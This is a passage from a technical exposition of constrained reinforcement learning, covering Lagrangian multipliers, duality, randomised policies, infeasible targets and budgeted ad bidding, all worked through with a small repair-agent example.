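$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}[\text{success}]\ge\tau ,$$

where $\Pi_B$ is the set of policies that observe the augmented state and never spend more than $B$. The budget determines which policies are allowed, and the target is an expectation constraint on the policies that remain.

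Earlier work often imposes only one of the two requirements. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, train robots to use as little control effort as possible while keeping their expected return above a lower bound. They point out that such a target rules out training methods that must start from a policy satisfying the constraint, since an untrained agent can't yet do the task. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* imposes only the hard limit, for example $0.50 per task, and maximises the success rate within it.

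One could also give the budget a multiplier and treat both requirements as averages, but this gives up the guarantee that every episode stays within budget. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two approaches for controllers that choose how long to wait before acting again. It reports no hard violations with an override, which prevents them by construction. With a multiplier and a tolerance of 0.01, the violation rate on a simulated quadrotor was 35% for the best saved policy and 59% for the final one. Xu and colleagues cite the instability of multiplier methods as their reason for recording the budget in the state.

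### A payment for each success

A Lagrangian method replaces the target with a payment of λ, the multiplier, for each successful episode:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[\text{success}]-\tau\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0 .$$

If a policy misses the target, the bracket is negative and $L$ grows without limit as λ rises. If it meets the target, the largest value of $L$ is the expected cost, which occurs at λ = 0. The combined problem is therefore to find the policy that minimizes the maximum of $L$ over λ.

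The dual problem reverses the order. It first finds the policy that minimises $L$ for each λ, and then the λ for which this minimum is largest. This is easier because, for a fixed λ, only an ordinary MDP remains, in which the agent pays for its attempts and earns λ for a repair. With a budget of 4, the solutions are:

| Multiplier λ | Best policy | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | give up at once | 0 | 0 |
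| 2.5 to 65 | four cheap attempts | 0.8704 | 2.176 |
| above 65 | cheap, then strong | 0.88 | 2.8 |

A cheap attempt is worth making when 0.4λ exceeds the 1 unit it uses, so the agent starts working at λ = 2.5. Switching to "cheap, then strong" uses 65 more units for each additional repair, as calculated earlier, so the agent switches at λ = 65.

Since nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, training usually alternates between two updates:

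$$\pi_k\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi_B}L(\pi,\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\tau-\hat p_k)\} .$$

The first finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The second measures that policy's success rate $\hat p_k$ and raises the multiplier if the rate is below the target, or lowers it if the rate is above. The step size η determines how fast the multiplier changes. In practice, training improves the policy a little each round instead of solving the first problem completely.

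*PROTEUS* (2026) uses this rule to train a router that must reach a chosen accuracy at low cost. It measures accuracy on batches of 32 queries, so if each answer is scored right or wrong, one answer changes the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Single updates are therefore noisy, and only their average is informative. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the length of a language model's responses. It keeps the standard multiplier update but changes the cost used in the policy update.

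Suppose the repair target is 0.875, between the success rates of the two useful policies. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, the multiplier passes 2.5 after three updates. The agent then makes four cheap attempts and misses the target by 0.0046. Each update adds only that amount to the multiplier, so it takes about 13,600 more updates to reach 65. With a larger step size, the multiplier reaches 65 in fewer updates but then moves further at each update.

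Large multipliers can also destabilise training by making the values the agent has to learn very large. Bohez and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ, which turns the two terms into a weighted average. At λ = 65, success has a weight of 65/66 and cost a weight of 1/66.

### Why the dual problem has the same answer

In general, the dual problem only gives a lower bound on the cost. Here the bound is exact, a property called strong duality. Strong duality is not obvious in this case because the success rate is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. For example, the probability of reaching the fourth attempt involves the product of the probabilities of choosing the first three.

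The problem becomes linear if one describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times per episode that it takes each action in each augmented state. Let $x_b$ and $y_b$ be the expected numbers of cheap and strong attempts with $b$ units left. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_b (x_b+3y_b),\qquad \mathbb{P}[\text{success}]=\sum_b(0.4\,x_b+0.8\,y_b).$$

The numbers also have to be consistent with one another. The agent starts with 4 units, so $x_4+y_4\le 1$. It has 3 units left only after a failed cheap attempt, so $x_3+y_3\le 0.6\,x_4$. With 1 unit left, $x_1\le 0.6\,x_2+0.2\,y_4$. The gap between the two sides of each inequality is the probability that the agent gives up at that point. The hard budget sets $y_2$, $y_1$ and the variables for all attempts with no money left to zero.

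These conditions are all linear, and so are the objective and the target. The combined problem is therefore a linear program, and for linear programs with an optimal solution the original and dual problems have the same value. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) also carries out its analysis in terms of occupancy measures. For a target of 0.875, the solution is:

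| Units left | Expected cheap attempts | Expected strong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.2875 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1125 | 0 |

The agent makes on average 1.6125 cheap and 0.2875 strong attempts per episode. Its mean cost is 1.6125 + 3 × 0.2875 = 2.475, and its success rate is 0.4 × 1.6125 + 0.8 × 0.2875 = 0.875. The dual problem gives the same cost. At λ = 65, $L$ is 2.176 + 65 × 0.0046 = 2.475 for four cheap attempts and 2.8 − 65 × 0.005 = 2.475 for "cheap, then strong".

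Dividing each entry in a row by the probability of reaching that row's state gives the policy. The agent has 3 units left with probability 0.6, and should then make a strong attempt with probability 0.2875/0.6, or about 0.48, and otherwise continue with cheap attempts. This is the only state in which it randomises. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the best policy for a CMDP with $L$ constraints may randomise in up to $L$ states. This problem has only one expectation constraint because the hard budget is already part of the state.

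The mixture costs 0.325 less per episode on average than the best deterministic policy that meets the target, "cheap, then strong", which has a mean cost of 2.8. Each episode still costs at most 4, whatever the outcome of the random choice.

### Why no fixed multiplier selects the mixture

Strong duality gives the optimal cost and the optimal multiplier, λ = 65, but it does not determine the optimal policy. At λ = 65, $L$ has the same value for "cheap, then strong", for four cheap attempts, and for every mixture of the two, so a solver can return any of them, not necessarily the optimal mixture with weight 0.48. If λ is just below 65, the solver returns four cheap attempts, which miss the target, and if λ is just above 65, it returns "cheap, then strong", which costs more than necessary.

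Adjusting λ more finely can't solve this, because an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy. Whenever the constrained problem needs randomisation, the right multiplier makes two or more policies tie for best.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how a fixed multiplier can fail. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to a region, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss is optimal and gives each place a third of the time. A fixed multiplier for each region acts as a constant reward for time spent there. If both regions' rewards are below the reward for being at the base, the agent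 spends half its time at the base, the most possible. If one region's reward is higher than the other two rewards, the agent stays in that region for ever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

The alternating updates can still produce the right average. In the repair problem, the multiplier rises by 0.0046η after a round with four cheap attempts and falls by 0.005η after a round with "cheap, then strong". It stays near 65 only if the second policy is in use a fraction $f$ of the time, where

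$$0.0046\,(1-f)=0.005\,f,$$

which gives $f\approx0.48$, the weight in the optimal mixture. The average over many rounds is therefore right, although every single round uses one of the two deterministic policies. Stopping the training and keeping the latest policy loses this property.

One way to meet the target on average is to store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random for each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead continue to update the multiplier after training. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind its target, and the policy observes it as part of its state, so it can respond as soon as the multiplier changes. They prove that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin,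 that rewards are bounded, and that the measured averages are unbiased. In a test where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

For a small problem such as the repair task, it is easier to solve the linear program and randomise with 3 units left.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) overlooks the need for mixtures. The method chooses how many responses, from 1 to 16, a language model generates for each question before taking a majority vote, to maximise accuracy within a limit on the average number of responses. For a given penalty per response, each question has its own best number of responses, and the average falls in steps as the penalty rises. Zhai and colleagues state that strong duality holds exactly for a finite set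 of questions with one number each, but this is not true in general. Suppose there is one question and the model has two options. The first uses 1 unit of compute and is correct with probability 0.5, and the second uses 3 units and is correct with probability 0.9. If the limit is 2 units, only the first option is allowed, so the accuracy is 0.5. The dual value is 0.7, which requires a coin toss between the two options.

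The error is small when there are many questions, because at most one of them needs a mixture. It is at most half a percentage point on each 200-question test set. With DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics, the chosen prices led to average costs of 1.51, 1.95 and 3.02 for limits of 1.5, 2 and 3. A classifier trained to imitate the resulting choices answered 56.2% of questions correctly at an average cost of 1.87, compared with 51.7% when every question got two responses.

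### What changes with neural networks

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for a general class of policies, which need not come from a finite table. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, and even if it can represent two of them, it may not be able to represent their average. Strong duality then holds only approximately, though the approximation is good if the network is flexible enough. In the repair problem, for example, a network that always picks one action can't do better than a cost of 2.8 for a target of 0.875, while the dual value remains 2.475.

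Training is a separate difficulty, because the alternating updates assume that it finds the best policy for each multiplier, which it generally can't guarantee for a network. For this reason, *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which trains a neural router with a multiplier for its token budget, does not claim convergence to the best constrained policy. Standard convergence proofs need convexity, a bounded and closed set of solutions, and well-controlled updates. The paper proves only that the multiplier stays positive, rises when the expected cost is over budget, and falls when it is under. Averaging is also harder, because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that one would have to store all of the networks.

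Uncertainty about the environment can break strong duality even without neural networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the constraint must hold for the worst case. A policy then has a different occupancy measure for each possible probability, so the linear program no longer describes the problem. The original and dual problems in this example have different values, but they match when the range shrinks to a single number.

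### Automated ad bidding

Advertising platforms combine a budget with an average target on a very large scale. An advertiser sets a budget and a target return on spend, which is the minimum value of sales or clicks per unit of money, and a program then bids in auctions for advertising space. In *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints*, Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2023) cite Google Ads and Meta Ads Manager, where advertisers enter the same target inverted, as a cost per action or per result. In their model, both the budget and the target hold only in expectation, because the number of auctions is so large.

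Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022), in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, make the budget hard. An episode is a sequence of $T$ auctions. In auction $t$, the bidder learns the value $v_t$ of the advertising slot, which is at most 1, and then bids. The aim is to obtain as much value as possible without exceeding the budget, while the total value is at least as high as the total payment. (A different target only rescales the values.)

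The bidder may lose money on some slots if its gains on others cover the loss. Suppose every slot is worth 0.5, but half cost 0.25 and half cost 1. The bidder gains 0.25 on each cheap slot and loses 0.5 on each expensive one, so it can buy all the cheap slots and half of the expensive ones and still break even.

If money is not short, Feng and colleagues set the bid to

$$b_t=v_t+\frac{v_t}{\lambda_t},$$

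where λ is the multiplier for the return target. With λ = 2, the bidder offers 0.75 for each slot and gets only the inexpensive ones. With λ = 0.9, it offers 1.06 and gets them all, which breaks the target. A fixed multiplier can't buy half of the expensive slots, for the same reason that no fixed multiplier selects the repair mixture. So the algorithm adjusts λ after every auction:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,e^{-(\text{value}-\text{payment})/\sqrt T},\qquad\lambda_1=1 .$$

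Multiplying out the updates gives $\lambda = e^{D/\sqrt T}$, where $D$ is the shortfall so far, total payment minus total value. The payment never exceeds the bid, so one auction adds at most $v_t/\lambda_t\le 1/\lambda_t$ to the shortfall. Once $D$ exceeds $\sqrt T\ln T$, λ exceeds $T$, and each further auction adds at most $1/T$. All the remaining auctions together add at most about 1, so the shortfall never exceeds $2\sqrt T\ln T$.

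| Auctions | Largest possible shortfall | Per auction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1,842 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 27,631 | 0.028 |
| 100 million | 368,414 | 0.0037 |

Values are measured relative to the best possible slot, which counts as 1. If an auction brings in only 0.01 on average, a million auctions yield 10,000 in total, so a shortfall bound of 27,631 is useless because it exceeds everything the bidder earns. The more rarely the bidder wins something valuable, the more auctions it takes for the guarantee to become meaningful.

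For the budget, the algorithm has a second multiplier, μ, and the bid becomes $v_t(1+\lambda_t)/(\mu_t+\lambda_t)$. This multiplier rises when spending runs ahead of plan, which lowers the bids so that the money lasts. A separate check guarantees that the bidder never overspends. No payment can exceed 1, and the bidder bids zero once it has less than 1 unit left. Stopping this way leaves less than 1 unit unspent.

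These two guarantees hold for every sequence of auctions, which is stronger than an expectation constraint. They require a truthful auction, where a bidder gains nothing by bidding below its true valuation, such as a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest competing bid. The maximum payment must also be known, and the bidder must know its value before it bids. For the expected total value to be within order $\sqrt T$ of the best possible, the auctions must also be independent draws from one distribution, and the budget must grow in proportion to $T$.

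The most doubtful assumption is that the bidder knows each slot's value. That value usually depends on whether someone buys the product, which the bidder can only predict. *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (Han, Gan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the true value with the upper end of a prediction interval. The budget is still safe, because the budget check doesn't use the value. The return guarantee becomes weaker, allowing payments of up to $1+d/v_{\min}$ times the total value, plus a shortfall of order $\sqrt T\ln T$, where $d$ is the largest prediction error and $v_{\min}$ is the smallest value. With an error of 0.05 and a smallest value of 0.1, payments could be 1.5 times the total value before adding the shortfall. If some slots are worth almost nothing, the factor is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

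In simulations with data from Alibaba, the method did much better than this bound suggests. Under a score that penalises missing the target, it achieved 99.1% of the score of a bidder that used the true values. Bidding on the plain predictions achieved 98.6%. But the predictions in this test were unbiased and very precise, which favours both methods.

Feng and colleagues can also remove the shortfall. The bidder first bids exactly the value of each slot, which can never cause a loss, until it has a surplus of $2\sqrt T\ln T$. It then switches to the ordinary algorithm, which can use up at most that surplus. With a million auctions and an average surplus of 0.1 per auction, the first phase lasts about 276,000 auctions. This phase also raises the expected loss of value from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt T\ln T$, provided that the average surplus doesn't vanish as $T$ grows.

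### Stricter targets

If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the probability that at least 90 of the next 100 repairs succeed is only 58%. An owner who wants that probability to be 95% needs a true rate of about 94%. In the repair problem, a budget of 5 achieves a success rate of 92.8%, which gives a probability of 89%, so the owner has to raise the budget to 6.

If each episode simply succeeds or fails, targets for a quantile or for the worst episodes add nothing to a target for the average. When the success rate $p$ is at least 90%, the worst tenth of episodes contains all the failures, so its success rate is $1-10(1-p)$. Requiring 50% in the worst tenth is therefore the same as requiring 95% overall. The targets differ when episodes receive graded scores. An agent that always scores 0.9 has a lower average than one that scores 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest, but it always scores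 at least 0.8, while the other does so in only 95% of episodes. A designer can require scores of at least 0.8 in a given share of episodes by counting those episodes as successes and setting a target for the success rate. The agent must then keep track of its score so far, and training treats a score of 0.79 as no better than 0.

Requiring an algorithm to meet the target at every stage of learning creates a different problem. Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty*, study advertisers who set bids each day without knowing the expected clicks and costs. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee that both the share of days with a violation and the average loss of revenue go to zero. The best permissible bids may lie exactly on the limit, and no finite amount of data can show that they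 aren't slightly beyond it. Allowing a small tolerance in both constraints makes the two goals compatible.

An owner may also want the target to hold for each group of tasks separately. Suppose again that half of all faults are easy, with a success probability of 0.8 per one-unit attempt, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.2. If only one-unit attempts are available, an agent with a budget of 4 repairs 99.8% of the easy faults and 59% of the hard ones, or 79% overall. This meets an average target of 75%, but reaching 75% on the hard faults alone requires a budget of 7. Targets for rare groups are also harder to check. If a group makes up 1% of tasks, measuring its success rate as precisely as the overall rate takes 100 times as many episodes.

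Each group needs its own multiplier. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* similarly uses a separate constraint for each budget size. Lamb and colleagues divide a budget's multiplier by the probability of drawing it in training, so that the penalty for a rarely used budget has enough influence. They also cap the resulting penalties, so the method can't guarantee that the agent reaches the required rate.

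The strictest version sets a target for every state. Bohez and colleagues use it for walking robots, because a constant speed is better than one that is right only on average. The multiplier then becomes a function of the state, which has infinitely many values to learn if there are infinitely many states. Bohez and colleagues represent this function with a neural network, assuming that similar states need similar multipliers, and *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same. But the target may be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that starts out hanging down can't earn the reward for being upright until it has swung up.

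## When no policy can meet the target

With a hard budget of 4, the repair agent can repair at most 88% of faults. If the owner asks for 95%, more training won't help, because no policy can reach that rate.

For a hard budget $B$, let $p^*(B)$ be the highest success rate of any policy that never spends more than $B$. The budget and a target τ are *jointly feasible* if

$$\zeta=p^*(B)-\tau\ \ge 0 .$$

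The margin ζ is the *slack*, which many papers call the Slater constant. For a target of 95%, the slack is −0.07 with a budget of 4, −0.022 with 5 and 0.01 with 6, so the owner needs a budget of 6. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since an agent can stay within the budget by giving up at once, or repair every fault by repeating attempts that each use little of the budget until one works.

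Feasibility also depends on how strictly the budget applies:

| How a limit of 4 applies | Is a 95% success rate feasible? |
|---|---|
| In every episode | no, the maximum is 88% |
| In all but a fraction δ of episodes | yes, if δ is at least 0.07 |
| On average | yes, at a mean cost of 2.375 |

In the second row, episodes that stay within the limit contribute at most 0.88 to the success rate, so the other 0.07 must come from episodes that exceed the limit. The agent can achieve this by trying "cheap, then strong" and, in 58% of the episodes where both fail, continuing until an attempt works. In the third row, the agent gives up at once in 5% of episodes and, in the rest, makes cheap attempts until one works.

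In *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) study a general form of the same question, whether an agent can reach a goal at a total cost of at most ℓ with probability at least α. They add the running total to the state and compute the highest possible probability with a linear program. Computing time grows with both the budget and the size of the task. In their example, a commuter wants to reach work within 40 minutes. Cycling always takes 45 minutes, and driving takes 33 on average but 71 in heavy traffic. The train arrives within 40 minutes 99% of the time. The commuter can therefore meet a 95% target but can't be sure of arriving within 40 minutes every day. If the limit were 45 minutes, cycling would meet it every day.

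### A multiplier that never settles

A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier whenever the success rate is below the target. With a budget of 4 and a target of 95%, every allowed policy falls short by at least 0.07, so every update adds at least 0.07η to the multiplier, which grows without limit.

With a step size of η = 1, the multiplier passes 65 after about 780 updates, and the agent switches from four cheap attempts to "cheap, then strong". No better policy exists, but the shortfall remains, so the multiplier keeps growing and reaches about 710 after 10,000 updates.

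By then, cost hardly affects training. "Cheap, then strong" and "strong, then cheap" both succeed 88% of the time, but their mean costs are 2.8 and 3.2. An exact solver would still pick the order with the lower mean cost. An agent that learns from the combined objective has to detect this difference of 0.4 despite much larger random variation. Each episode's success or failure changes the objective by 710, so at an 88% success rate the standard deviation is about 230 per episode. The agent would need roughly 330,000 episodes with each policy just to bring the standard error of each mean down to 0.4.

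Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show a similar failure with a simulated robot. The robot has to monitor two areas for minimum amounts of time and a third for as long as possible. When they set minimums that the robot could not meet, a standard method produced a policy that never monitored the third area.

Ubisoft, the video-game company, describes how such multipliers destabilise training in its summary of *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022). To fix this, the paper uses weights that add up to 1, as Bohez and colleagues do. This limits the size of each training step, but an impossible constraint can still take almost all of the weight.

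In convex problems, a growing multiplier does less harm. In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) analyse a method that adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual Lagrangian. They prove that, under mild conditions, its solutions approach those of the "closest feasible problem", which minimises the violation first and then optimises the objective. The repair problem is convex when written in terms of occupancy measures, and its closest feasible solution is "cheap, then strong". The proof requires the errors in each round of optimisation to shrink quickly, which neural-network training can't guarantee.

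The Lagrangian can prove that a target is impossible. For any multiplier, the minimum of $L$ over the allowed policies is a lower bound on the cost of every policy that meets the target. At λ = 23, this minimum is 2.176 + 23 × 0.0796 = 4.007. Since no allowed policy costs more than 4, none can meet the target. This proof requires the true minimum. A trained policy may not reach it, and its value of $L$ would then be too high to serve as a lower bound.

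### What a cap on the multiplier conceals

Many algorithms cap the multiplier, which is safe if the slack is known. Suppose a policy beats the target by a slack of ζ, and its expected cost is $\Delta C$ higher than that of the best policy that meets the target. The optimal multiplier is then at most $\Delta C/\zeta$, because with a higher one the more successful policy would have a lower Lagrangian than the optimal policy. For a budget of 4 and a target of 87.5%, "cheap, then strong" beats the target by 0.005 and has an expected cost 0.325 higher than the optimal mixture, so the bound is 0.325/0.005 = 65. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) likewise uses a cap inversely proportional to the slack.

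For an infeasible target there is no such bound, and the cap is arbitrary. Suppose the designer sets the cap at 50 and the target at 95%. The multiplier climbs to 50 and stays there, and the agent makes four cheap attempts, for a success rate of 87.04%. Training appears to have converged, but the agent falls short of both the target and the best possible rate of 88%. With the same cap, a feasible target of 87.5% leads to the same multiplier and policy. So if the multiplier stays at its cap and the agent keeps missing the target, either the target is infeasible or the cap is too low.

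Mathematically, a cap of $U$ replaces the target with a fixed price, because the agent then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[C]+U\max(0,\ \tau-p),$$

where $p$ is its success rate. A designer who caps the multiplier at 50 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that one additional repair is worth at most 50 units of money.

### Why a trained agent misses its target

A persistent shortfall does not prove that the target is impossible, because the policy class may be too limited. For example, with a budget of 4, a policy that can only repeat one kind of attempt reaches at most 87.04%, so it misses a target of 87.5% that the policy "cheap, then strong" can meet.

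Training can also miss a good policy that the policy class contains. In one of Ubisoft's tests, an agent had to reach a goal while respecting up to five constraints, such as staying out of lava and not running out of energy. An ordinary Lagrangian method made the agent so cautious that it never learned to reach the goal. When the researchers added reaching the goal as a constraint, the agent learned to do so while respecting the other constraints. This showed that the constraints were compatible, although the first training run had looked the same as a run on an impossible task.

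Another possible cause is estimation error. With a budget of 6, the policy "strong, strong" has a true success rate of 96%, but in a test of 200 episodes it will score below 95% about 18% of the time.

Finally, bad luck can make success impossible within a single episode. With a budget of 4, an agent whose cheap and strong attempts have both failed has no money left and can't succeed. Milder bad luck is normal even when the target is feasible. With a budget of 6, the agent fails its first strong attempt in 20% of episodes, and its chance of success is then only 80%. The overall success rate is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%, and the target applies to this average, not to the chance that remains after a failure.

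| Cause | Check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible target | Solve the problem exactly, or compute the Lagrangian bound | Usually practical only for small or simplified versions |
| Weak policy class or failed training | Try a larger network, or train for success alone within the budget | Another failure doesn't rule out either cause |
| Estimation error | Run more episodes | Slow if the success rate is close to the target |
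| Bad luck in an episode | Look up the best success rate from the current augmented state | Needs a good estimate of that rate |

The hardest distinction is between an impossible target and a weak policy or failed training. One policy that meets the target proves it feasible, but failed training runs, however many, don't prove it impossible. For example, Tetteh and Fleming found no tail-safe policy on some navigation tasks, but one may still exist.

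Even for one-step decisions, infeasibility is harder to establish than feasibility, because it requires evidence against every action rather than one action that meets the constraints. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods for constrained bandits, which are one-step problems with unknown average results, assume that a feasible action exists. The paper gives a test of that assumption for problems where average results depend linearly on a $d$-dimensional action. If the best action meets or misses the constraints by a margin of Γ, the test takes on the order of $d^2/\Gamma^2$ samples, ignoring logarithms. It is usually quicker than finding the best feasible action, since the action that satisfies the constraints by the widest margin is enough to show feasibility.

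In the repair problem, suppose the owner wants a standard error of half the margin. Checking that "cheap, then strong" misses the 95% target takes about 86 episodes, because its margin is 0.07. Checking that "strong, strong" meets the target takes about 1,540 episodes, because its margin is only 0.01.

### Targets that are only just feasible

When the slack is positive but small, learning a policy that fully meets the target takes many samples. This goal is called *strict feasibility*, and it requires the learned policy to satisfy the constraint but lets its reward fall short of the best by up to ε. *Relaxed feasibility* also lets the policy violate the constraint by up to ε.

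Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, compare the two for tasks that never end, where rewards and constraints apply to long-run averages. The algorithm can ask a simulator for a sample of what follows any action in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SAK}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{SAK}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

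where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $K$ is larger if the process takes long to settle into its long-run behaviour or if its starting state has a large effect on total reward.

The extra factor of $1/\zeta^2$ comes from the safety margin that strict feasibility requires. To meet the true constraint despite estimation errors, the algorithm enforces a slightly stricter one. The reward lost is at most the margin times the multiplier, which can be as large as about $1/\zeta$. To keep the loss below ε, the margin must be of order εζ, and the estimates must be at least that accurate. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy, hence $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the constraint instead, and an accuracy of order ε is enough.

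Wei and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor in the worst case, although part of this proof covers only algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. For the repair problem with a target of 87.5%, the factor would be:

| Budget | Best success rate | Slack | $1/\zeta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.053 | 356 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.085 | 138 |

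One more unit of budget reduces the worst-case data requirement by a factor of more than 100. A problem this small needs far less data in practice, but the worst-case rates show how sharply the difficulty rises when the budget is barely large enough to meet the target.

The same pattern holds in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies an agent that learns from complete episodes of $H$ steps, without a simulator. It gives bounds of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. The strict bound is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$, which is again the inverse square of the slack when slack is measured as a share of the largest possible total. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) considers several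 targets, and even its relaxed bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

All of these bounds assume that the problem is feasible. Wei and colleagues' strict algorithm also needs a positive lower bound on the slack as an input, so someone has to know before learning begins that some policy can meet the target with at least that much slack.

### Lowering the target at a price

If the target turns out to be impossible, the owner can lower it, and Ding and colleagues automate this. The designer specifies a price $h(\xi)$ for lowering the target by ξ, and training chooses the policy and the reduction together. For the repair problem this means

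$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_B,\ \xi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]+h(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{success}]\ge\tau-\xi .$$

At the solution, the price of lowering the target a little further equals the cost this would save. Ding and colleagues call this a resilient equilibrium, adapting an idea that *Resilient Constrained Learning* introduced for supervised learning. With a budget of 4, a target of 95% and a price of $h(\xi)=\alpha\xi^2$, the results are:

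| α | Success rate | Mean cost | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | give up at once |
| 10 | 0.825 | 2.06 | four cheap attempts in 95% of episodes, otherwise give up |
| 100 | 0.8704 | 2.18 | four cheap attempts |
| 500 | 0.88 | 2.80 | cheap, then strong |

The designer no longer has to know which targets are feasible but must choose α, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. A quadratic penalty on reducing the target also lowers feasible targets, because the penalty for the first small reduction is almost zero. With α = 100 and a feasible target of 85%, the agent reaches only 83.75%. A linear penalty, like the one implied by a multiplier cap, does not change a feasible target if the penalty is high enough.

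Ding and colleagues prove that the average loss and the average violation of the relaxed constraints shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates. In the three-area experiment, their method relaxed the minimum times and produced a policy that covered all three areas.

### Ranking the requirements

A designer who can't put a number on how bad each violation is may still know which requirement matters most. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, train a simulated car to copy an expert driver under two constraints. The car must brake hard enough for pedestrians, and its total acceleration, which includes braking, must stay below a limit. These constraints can conflict. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 8 metres of free road needs a deceleration of 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m/s² to stop,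 which would exceed a limit of 5 m/s².

Their method gives each constraint its own penalty weight and shrinks the acceleration weight relative to the pedestrian weight. In convex problems where the top-ranked constraint is feasible, they prove that the method ends up satisfying it. The method then minimizes the violation of the lower-ranked constraint and copies the expert as well as it can within those limits.

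| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal rank | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrians first | 0% |

When the two constraints had equal rank, the car violated both, though less than the expert did. Ranking pedestrian safety first eliminated collisions, but the car broke the acceleration limit. The neural network in this small simulation does not satisfy the convexity assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee the result.

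In the repair problem, "cheap, then strong" is the best policy when the budget ranks first, the target second and the mean cost third. If the target ranks above the budget, the chosen policy must exceed the budget in at least 7% of episodes.

Ranking has a theoretical advantage over constraints. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that with ranked objectives, as in ordinary MDPs, one fixed policy can be optimal from every starting state. But under a ranking, no saving can justify even the slightest loss on a higher-ranked objective. The repair agent would therefore choose "cheap, then strong" over four cheap attempts, however large the difference in mean cost. For neural networks, *LPPG-RL* (2025) computes a policy gradient (a direction of improvement) for each ranked objective or constraint and searches for an update that respects the ranking.

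### Making the shortfall as small as possible

With a single target and a fixed hard budget, the simplest approach is to train for success alone within the budget, which gives an estimate of $p^*(B)$. The designer can then set the target slightly below this estimate and train again to reduce cost. In the repair problem, a target of 88% requires a mean cost of 2.8, while 87.5% requires only 2.475. This approach requires a second round of training, and if the first round misses the best policy, the new target will be too low.

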